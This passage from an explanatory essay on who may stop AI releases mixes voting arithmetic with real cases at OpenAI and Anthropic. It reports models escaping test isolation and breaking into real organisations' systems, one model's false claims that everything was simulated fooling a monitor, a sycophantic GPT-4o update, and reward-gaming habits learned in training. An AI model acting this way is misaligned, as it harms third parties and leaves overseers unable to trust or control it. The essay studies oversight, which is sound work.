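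The firm can bring more of the work inside as it grows. Gomez and colleagues describe how Monzo, a British online bank, relied entirely on an outside provider for internal audit in 2018, then combined outside and internal staff, and had a largely internal team by 2024. A firm that cannot yet afford outside review can still limit the harm from a mistake, for example by offering its product to only a few known customers and leaving out the most dangerous features.

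## Should one person be able to stop a release, or should it take several?

Even an independent reviewer like Imran might approve a filter that does not work or refuse one that does, so Tarnbrook also has to decide how many people's judgement to rely on. It can let any reviewer stop a release, require a set number to agree, or leave the decision to one person. These rules differ in how often they let a dangerous release through and how often they hold up a safe one.

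### The arithmetic of the three rules

Suppose n reviewers judge a release independently. Each would stop a dangerous release with probability d and a safe one with probability f. If any one of them can stop it, the release goes ahead only when all n approve, so the chances of a stop are:

Dangerous release: 1 − (1 − d)^n

Safe release: 1 − (1 − f)^n

If at least k of n reviewers must agree to stop a release, the chance of a stop is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for every j from k to n. Here p is d or f, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n.

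The table uses five reviewers, d = 0.5 and f = 0.05. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any AI company.

| Rule | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 50% | 5% |
| Any one of five can stop | 97% | 23% |
| Two of five must agree | 81% | 2% |
| Three of five must agree | 50% | 0.1% |
| All five must agree | 3% | Almost none |

Stopping a release when two of five reviewers object does better in both columns than relying on one person, although it takes five people's time. Letting any one of the five stop a release catches the largest share of dangerous releases, but it would also hold up nearly a quarter of the safe ones. In about 90% of those false alarms, only one reviewer objects.

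Exactly one of the five reviewers objects in 16% of dangerous releases and 20% of safe ones, so on these numbers a lone objection is weak evidence. But this calculation treats every objection as an opinion of equal weight, and Joan's rests on a failed test. If Tarnbrook only counted votes, four colleagues who had not read her report could outvote her. Tarnbrook should therefore make a failed test stop the release automatically, and use the counting rules for matters of judgement.

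### Sah and Stiglitz on accepting and rejecting projects

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the theory behind these rules in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two kinds of organisation. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so a rejection at any level stops it. In what they called a polyarchy, one person's approval is enough, so a project fails only if everyone rejects it.

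*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees in which a set number of members must approve a project. Requiring more approvals means that fewer bad projects are accepted but more good ones are rejected. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) found this pattern in more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Choosing shares is very different from releasing a model, but the result suggests that the theory holds in real organisations, where office politics and imitation also affect decisions.

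The best number of approvals depends partly on a ratio that Sah and Stiglitz call β:

β = (share of bad projects × loss from accepting one) ÷ (share of good projects × gain from accepting one)

When β is 1 and reviewers are equally likely to make either mistake, a simple majority is best. As β rises, the organisation should require more approvals. With the five reviewers in the table, letting any one of them stop a release is best once β is above about 1.3.

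For Tarnbrook, the loss is the harm from a dangerous release, and the gain is what the company forgoes by stopping a safe one. If one in ten planned releases is dangerous, β is above 1.3 when the loss is more than about 12 times the gain. If the loss is between 0.6 and 12 times the gain, it is best to require two of the five people to stop a release.

The length of the stop therefore matters. If a two-day stop costs $200,000, letting anyone impose it is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $2.3 million. If a stop lasts for months and costs $10 million, the harm would have to exceed $117 million. A failure of the pathogen filter could cause more than $117 million in harm, while a formatting fault in the chat window would probably cause less than $2.3 million.

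Sah and Stiglitz also account for the work that reviewing takes. Five reviewers who work at the same time always do five reviews. If they work in sequence and stop at the first refusal, a dangerous release takes 1.9 reviews on average and a safe one takes 4.5. Working in sequence reduces the number of reviews but takes longer, and earlier approvals may influence later reviewers.

### Does the unilateralist's curse apply to vetoes?

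Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. In one example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. All want to do what is best, but each may misjudge the value of publishing. If each acts on their own judgement, the scientist who is most optimistic about publishing decides for the whole group.

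Let V be the true value of the action, and F the cumulative distribution of people's errors. The chance that at least one of n people acts when V is negative is:

1 − F(−V)^n

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, one person acting alone would make the mistake 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one makes it is 58%.

Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes, and call acting alone and vetoing alone "formally equivalent" with the sign reversed. If a release has a value of +1 and five people can each veto it, the chance that at least one of them will is 58%. The most pessimistic reviewer then decides for everyone, which is an argument against giving many people a permanent veto.

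However, one of the two mistakes can do much more harm than the other. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is worse when an action is irreversible than when people can undo it. If someone wrongly blocks a model today, Tarnbrook can still release it next week, but it cannot recall parameters that strangers have downloaded.

They also accept that the curse can do some good where other pressures discourage people from acting. If job insecurity and incentives to ship products make Tarnbrook's reviewers object too rarely, giving more of them a veto could bring the number of stops closer to the right level.

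Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including sharing evidence, letting one person decide and holding a vote. People can also raise their own threshold for acting. In the paper's example with four people, each should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be at least one standard deviation above zero. By the same reasoning, a reviewer with a veto should ask why nobody else has objected. If Joan finds that her colleagues never saw the attacks split across several messages, she should show them the results rather than defer to them.

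### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The figures in the table assume that each reviewer's mistakes are independent of the others', but all five might read the same incomplete report. Suppose that half the time they rely on the same information and reach the same verdict, and otherwise judge independently. If any one of them can stop a release, they catch 73% of dangerous releases instead of 97%. If two must agree, they catch 66% instead of 81%. If they always reached the same verdict, both rules would give the same result as one reviewer.

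A shared boss can do even more damage. Suppose the manager who promised the launch date also sets all five reviewers' bonuses, and this pressure cuts each reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous release from 50% to 10%. The reviewers would catch 41% of dangerous releases if any one of them could stop a release, but only 8% if two had to agree, so the pressure does more harm when stopping a release takes several people.

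Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much a group reduces its members' biases when it averages their scores. If the biases of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to this many independent reviewers:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 independent reviewers, and five with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7. Arbuzov notes that adding similar reviewers makes a panel's scores more consistent but leaves most of their shared bias in place, so a unanimous panel can look more reliable than it is.

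Breast cancer screening provides data on this question, because two radiologists often read the same mammogram. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, studied 106,093 mammograms in the Netherlands. One radiologist detected 63.9% of the cancers. If either of two radiologists could refer a woman for more tests, they would have detected 68.8%. Adding two radiographers, the staff who take the images, would have raised this to 76.9%. Two radiologists with the same ability whose misses were independent would have detected 87%. Two radiologists can miss the same cancer because it is hard for anyone to see or appears only after the screening. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, but tried not to look at it before deciding.

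A second opinion can still be worth having. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists had read without seeing each other's opinions. Either radiologist could call a woman back. The second reader found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms, or about six and a half for each extra cancer. The researchers considered this acceptable. Tarnbrook would likewise have to weigh the harm a second reviewer prevents against the delay they cause.

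AI reviewers share mistakes too. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, so five copies of one model would usually be almost no better than one copy. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge.

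Li and Hai then set the number of votes needed for approval according to the cost of each mistake. This reduced the average loss on their scale from 60.25, under majority voting, to 52.50. Accounting for correlations between errors reduced it further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from considering the costs, which a company can do before it has any data on how its reviewers' errors are correlated.

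Tarnbrook can make shared mistakes less likely by giving reviewers different tests to run and different managers to report to. Reviewers should also record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. In *Discrepant screening mammography assessments*, a study of 84,927 mammograms, the two readers had disagreed on 57% of the cases they referred when neither saw the other's opinion, and on 29% when the second reader could see the first's.

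### Temporary and final stops

Some screening programmes let one reader raise a concern and a group decide what to do about it. In *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, Robinson and Johnston (2024) reviewed 815 cases in which readers at one unit had disagreed. Consensus meetings called back 312 of the women, and doctors found cancer in 40 of them. The other 503 avoided further tests.

But the second step can also dismiss a correct warning. *Discrepant screening mammography assessments* estimated that letting a third radiologist settle disagreements would have cut the share of women called back from 3.4% to 2.2%, but also the share of cancers detected from 83.2% to 76.0%.

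A company can let any reviewer impose a short hold and give a named person the decision to lift it, much as the US offshore drilling rules do. A mistaken hold then delays work by a few days, while a mistaken decision to lift one could cause permanent harm. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues cite the pause as an example of how a group can avoid the unilateralist's curse.

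At Tarnbrook, five reviewers, including Joan and Pavel, could each hold a launch for two days while Imran examines the evidence. Based on the table's figures, together they would hold 97% of dangerous releases and 23% of safe ones. Suppose Imran then wrongly lifts 10% of the holds on dangerous releases and wrongly keeps 5% of those on safe ones. Tarnbrook would stop 87% of dangerous releases and impose a long delay on only 1% of safe ones. Both results are better than if two of the five had to agree, though nearly a quarter of safe releases would be delayed by up to two days.

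This works only if Imran is free to keep a hold in place. If pressure from Helen led him to lift 60% of the holds on dangerous releases, Tarnbrook would stop only 39% of dangerous releases, a smaller share than a single independent reviewer would stop.

Tarnbrook could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a launch for two days | Any one of the five reviewers | A mistake is cheap and easy to undo |
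| Lift the hold or extend it | Imran, in writing, after seeing the evidence | He needs time and information that the reviewer may not have had |
| Cancel the release for good | Helen, after hearing from Imran and the reviewers | A mistake could waste the whole investment |
| Publish the model's parameters | Imran, Helen and an outside reviewer must all approve | Nobody can undo it |

If Imran has not decided after two days, the hold should continue, because otherwise a manager could end it by keeping him busy. Five reviewers should not be able to extend a two-day hold to ten days by each imposing one over the same concern, so after Imran lifts a hold, a new one should require new evidence.

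The arrangement would help most if Joan got her result on the evening of 9 March, hours before the launch. She could hold the launch on her own, and Imran could read her report in the morning. After the launch, when a hold is more disruptive, Tarnbrook could let one reviewer restrict the model to vetted customers but require two to shut it down completely.

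## What happened when the authority to stop was tested?

Real developers have faced decisions like Tarnbrook's over tests, launches and training runs since at least 2022. The evidence about these decisions varies in quality, from accounts published by the companies themselves to cases where the only sources are court testimony or anonymous staff talking to reporters.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

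Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave the model to Microsoft, its largest investor, for use in the Bing search engine. The two companies had a joint safety board to review AI systems before release. Users in India were among the first to use Bing's new chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that they appeared to have used it months before February 2023, when it became notorious for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

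The board had the authority to refuse a test, but Microsoft had the model and ran the search engine, so it could go ahead without asking. Microsoft did so, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Windows Central summarised. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

OpenAI's directors learned of the incident by chance. According to Madhyamam, director Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

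It is less clear what Altman knew. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leaders at the time, which is hard to reconcile with its report that OpenAI had advised against the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, lists the test among the things Altman failed to tell the board. It adds that he told directors the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

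Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. OpenAI's advice and Altman's knowledge are still known only from press reports. Semafor reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before the chatbot's general launch. But OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of that launch too, according to the Wall Street Journal report covered in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

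These accounts mention no penalty for bypassing the joint board and no change to its powers. A technical lock would have helped more than a penalty. If Microsoft had needed a key from OpenAI to switch the model on for each new group of users, it could not have run the test without approval.

### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

A year later, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and removed Altman as chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", RTÉ reported. McCauley testified that the board was worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

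The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. It announced that he had not been consistently candid with the board but gave the public no examples.

McCauley and her colleagues then heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The vast majority of employees demanded Altman's return. Mira Murati, the technology chief, testified that he had undermined her and set executives against one another, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Within a week Altman was chief executive again, and McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, were leaving the board.

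In March 2024, OpenAI published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their discretion when they removed Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. They attributed the removal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. In an article for The Economist that May, Toner and McCauley argued that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, as Fortune (2024) reported.

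The testimony comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict on Musk's claims does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

If the WilmerHale findings are correct, the dismissal was not an attempt to stop a dangerous product. It still shows a limit of stop authority. The directors' legal power was never in doubt, but they could not make their decision last because OpenAI needed its staff to keep working and the directors had not persuaded them. Dismissal was also a drastic step for a board that doubted what it was hearing about safety reviews. Directors who could hold one release until they had read the joint board's records would have had a much smaller decision to defend.

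OpenAI brought in new directors and new governance rules. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Since OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, the board's Safety and Security Committee has had the narrower power to halt individual releases.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI was about to use its Preparedness Framework on a major new model, GPT-4o, for the first time. Its leaders had set a launch date in May, and members of the safety team saw that this left them too little time. Three people told the Washington Post that they felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

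The same leaders could have moved the launch date. The Safety Advisory Group could only advise them, and the preparedness team warned the group to expect limited time with the results. Employees complained, but the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week and the model launched on schedule. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the testing took nine days.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but considered a week sufficient. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", recognised that the launch had been stressful, and had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. So the dispute is over whether the tests were good enough. The article contains no evidence that they missed a dangerous capability.

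In April, the team's representative had also agreed a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Like Tarnbrook's fifty vetted customers, the earlier version would have made it easier to say no.

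A weakness of the plan was that it treated the absence of alarming results as permission to proceed. Less testing makes such results less likely, whatever the model can do. Tarnbrook's limit instead requires 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%. If Joan had only one day for her retest instead of three, she would make about 333 attempts. If one succeeded, she could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below 1.4%. That would not meet the limit, so cutting the test short would delay the launch.

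The team's representative said they had concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI had committed to giving the process more time in future.

### An update that "felt" slightly off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this happened.

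OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model in sessions that staff call "vibe checks". Before the launch, some of them reported that this model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the fault, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

None of the measurements supported them. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and a trial that measures users' approval is poorly suited to detecting a model that seeks it. The training had the same bias, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

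OpenAI does not say who could have stopped the update. At the time, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception were mainly used to track progress. Testers could report their unease, but no rule required OpenAI to act on it. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of their comments but decided to launch it, which it later described as "the wrong call".

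The company reversed the decision quickly. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, staff could clearly see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions late that night, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It then announced several changes to how it approves launches:

- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
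- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the user trials look good.
- Release checks will include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the same day that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the measurements overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, and if they feel uneasy about every update, their unease is not much of a warning. The commitment also leaves out how many testers must object and who weighs their objections. A short hold would suit this kind of evidence, because a few days would have been enough to ask the testers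 what felt wrong and write a test for it.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. It found that its models had also broken into the systems of real organisations.

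The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and in September Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

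| Model | What it did | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Nobody; it recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | The package registry's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, but nobody stopped the model |
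| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model itself, once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Nobody; it had tried to abort its task and could not |

Staff at Anthropic or Irregular could presumably have ended any of these runs. They had time to do so, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but nobody was watching. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions either.

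The delay came before anyone knew there was a problem. The earliest of the three incidents identified in July dated from April, about three months before the review. Anthropic did not find a fourth, from January, until August because its first search had missed a set of records. Staff saw signs of internet access on 23 July, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July.

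The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to give up. A model needs a way to end a task and alert a person when it detects that it should not continue. Anthropic has not yet investigated this incident as thoroughly as the others.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation. Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that the internet was real, and when researchers edited the record to make this clearer, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism in July, but that decision may have been luck. When researchers reran the model from points in the same record, it usually continued the attack.

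These findings are evidence against relying on a model to stop itself, and Anthropic's main remedy was to have software stop it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a classifier now monitors for models that probe or escape their test environment, or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company paused outside tests of unreleased models until the testers agreed to new practices, such as checking the isolation before every test, stating what is off limits, and monitoring runs live with the power to end them. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still off at the end of August.

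Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor as well. A monitor that can block actions should therefore check what the model is doing rather than rely on its explanation.

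METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating the incidents under an agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Its findings should be a better guide to who could have intervened than the company's own account.

### One model paused, another left running

OpenAI's break-in led to a longer stop. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The details are less certain because they come from Scott's August news brief in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* The brief says OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Mia Glaese, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running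 back to normal".

Scott also describes a new rule at OpenAI that alerts must reach staff within 30 minutes, and that a team must pause its work if it cannot quickly rule out a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so an engineer no longer has to prove that an alert is serious before work stops.

The same brief describes a warning that seems to have led to no action. A researcher found that Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit sexual content, which Anthropic's usage rules forbid, in response to ten out of ten direct requests. The researcher reported this through Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults, and reportedly received only automated replies. Anthropic had the power to restrict or withdraw the model but left it available, and customers sent it about 1.17 million requests on one day in August. Scott includes no reply from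 Anthropic, so the brief does not show whether the company accepts this account.

These two cases are not fair evidence that OpenAI stops dangerous models and Anthropic does not, because one involved a model that broke into another company and the other an older model that wrote things it should not have. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 would also have disrupted many customers, so a careful reviewer might well have left it running while engineers improved its filters. It is troubling, though, that as far as the researcher could tell, no person had considered the report.

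Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit, graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its maker. OpenAI scored highest, with three out of five, largely because it had paused work and described its steps. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. The grades cover only what companies publish, and a lawyer quoted in the brief said a company might stay silent because failing to keep a specific promise can count as deceptive marketing. Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

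### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the next generation of models. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had concluded that these models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

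Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He did not name the people who made it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions of this kind. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

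Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considered this a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one run while its other research continued, so its staff could use the time to prepare better methods for January.

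The two figures measure different effects of the delay. It gives a company's security engineers six more weeks to prepare protections against theft before the model exists, but it gives the world almost no extra time to prepare for dangerous AI. Lifland compares it with an experiment in which Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic kept this up through a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

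Others think both measures are far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared developing AI to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop the car. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer was so inadequate it left him nearly speechless.

The delay is more encouraging as a use of stop authority than as a way to slow AI down. In February, Anthropic dropped its public commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but nine months later it paused anyway. However, the people who chose this delay can also end it, and nobody outside the company can hold them to January or to the higher standard that the delay is supposed to achieve.

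### Stops that came to light later

Some stops become public only when a company has another reason to mention them. In its August post explaining its response to the break-ins, Anthropic also revealed two stops from earlier in the year.

In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had learned bad habits during reinforcement learning. It was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the training environments (the tasks and scoring programs the model practises on).

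By April, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to them for about a month. Teams rebuilt the system and had to get each repaired environment certified again before using it. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. But human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct alerts as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

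Older examples became public in the same way. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described holding back the first Claude model for about six months because of doubts about safety. In court testimony, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee mentioned the committee's two requests for delays.

This makes the public record a poor guide to how often stops succeed. Suppose a company faces 40 serious problems in a year, stops the work in 36 cases and fails to in four. If outsiders hear about three of the failures and only two of the successful stops, the company will appear to fail 60% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The record is also biased in companies' favour, because they choose which stops to describe and do not know about all their failures. If OpenAI had not disclosed its break-in, Anthropic might still be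 unaware of its own.

### Where stops failed and where they held

| Case | The warning | Who could stop the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | OpenAI reportedly advised against the test | The joint safety board | Microsoft went round it |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | Directors gathered evidence for about a year | The nonprofit's board | It reversed its decision within a week |
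| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Staff complained about the time allowed | OpenAI's leaders | They kept the date |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some testers felt uneasy | Nobody named | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | None for months | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic stopped all tests on the day it saw the signs |
| OpenAI's training, 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's leaders | They paused it |
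| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | A researcher reportedly got only automated replies | Anthropic | It left the model available |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Leaders wanted stronger protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They delayed the run |

Only the first two cases involve a clear authority that still failed, and clearer rules would not have changed either outcome. The joint board's authority failed because Microsoft could run the test without its help. The directors' authority failed because they depended on OpenAI's staff.

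Unclear authority did the most damage in April 2025. The testers' instinct was right, and the decision-makers considered it, but they had no rule for weighing it against favourable metrics. With Opus 4.6 and the cybersecurity tests, the problem arose earlier in the process. Either the warning seems not to have reached anyone who could act on it, or nobody was looking for one. A company can lose a great deal of time this way even when it has clearly defined who may stop what.

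When a stop held, senior people or the teams in charge had imposed it on their own company's work, and most of that work was testing or training that no customer was waiting for. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is the exception, and by then users could see the fault themselves. Leaders may find it easier to stop work that nobody outside the company has seen. They may also tell the public only about the stops they ordered themselves.

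No engineer or tester in these cases halted a release against the wishes of the people in charge. The staff who complained about GPT-4o's testing schedule and the testers who disliked the 2025 update came closest to Joan's position, and both models launched on the planned day.

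## Who answers for the decision, and what protects staff who object?

OpenAI staff complained about the GPT-4o testing schedule in 2024, and outsiders know this only because some of the staff spoke to reporters. A company can keep a better record of who decided, who disagreed and why. It also has to protect the people who disagreed, or they may keep quiet next time.

### Writing down an override

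The person who overrides a stop should sign the decision and give a reason before the release. A reason written afterwards is less useful, because by then the decider knows how things turned out. The people who objected should write their own objections, since a manager summarising them can turn "the filter fails" into "some concerns about the filter". Someone who took no part in the decision should read the record, and the company should set a date for reviewing it.

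Suppose Helen had refused to postpone Tarnbrook's launch in March 2027. Her record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model to the public on 10 March with version 1 of the pathogen filter |
| Decider | Helen, chief executive, 9 March 2027 |
| What she overrides | Imran's refusal to approve the filter on 5 March |
| Evidence she has read | Joan's full report: 18 of 200 attempts succeeded (9%); the limit is 1% |
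| Reason | Two customers may cancel contracts worth $4 million; few users will think of splitting a request |
| Least certain assumption | That few users will think of it; nobody has tested this |
| Condition | The service suspends any account after ten blocked requests |
| Imran's objection | "At 9% per attempt, an attacker has a 61% chance of succeeding before the suspension. A two-day delay would let us test the repair." |
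| Joan's objection | "I found this method without inside knowledge of the filter. Other people will find it too." |
| Ends | 16 March, unless Imran has approved a new version; at once if a real user gets past the filter |
| Outside reader | A director who is not an executive receives the record before launch and speaks to Imran alone |
| Review | The board, 9 April 2027, whatever has happened by then |

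Having to complete this form might change Helen's mind. She would have to put her name beside an untested assumption and Imran's figure of 61%, and explain why two days matter so much.

The board should hold the review even if nothing goes wrong. An override with a 5% chance of causing serious harm will usually cause none, so a board that looks only at results will conclude that Helen has good judgement. Over ten such overrides, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 40%.

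A candid record protects someone who decides carefully, as Imran's signed approval would protect him, though it could also give the other side evidence in court. Lawyers may object to it for that reason, and some companies will respond by writing as little as possible.

Under its policy, Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so people who did not make the decision can read them. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. In October 2024, Anthropic published some of its own lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Few companies publish such admissions, but Anthropic was assessing its own conduct when it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

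### Who pays when a release breaks the law

The EU and US laws on frontier AI penalise the company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. From January 2027, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

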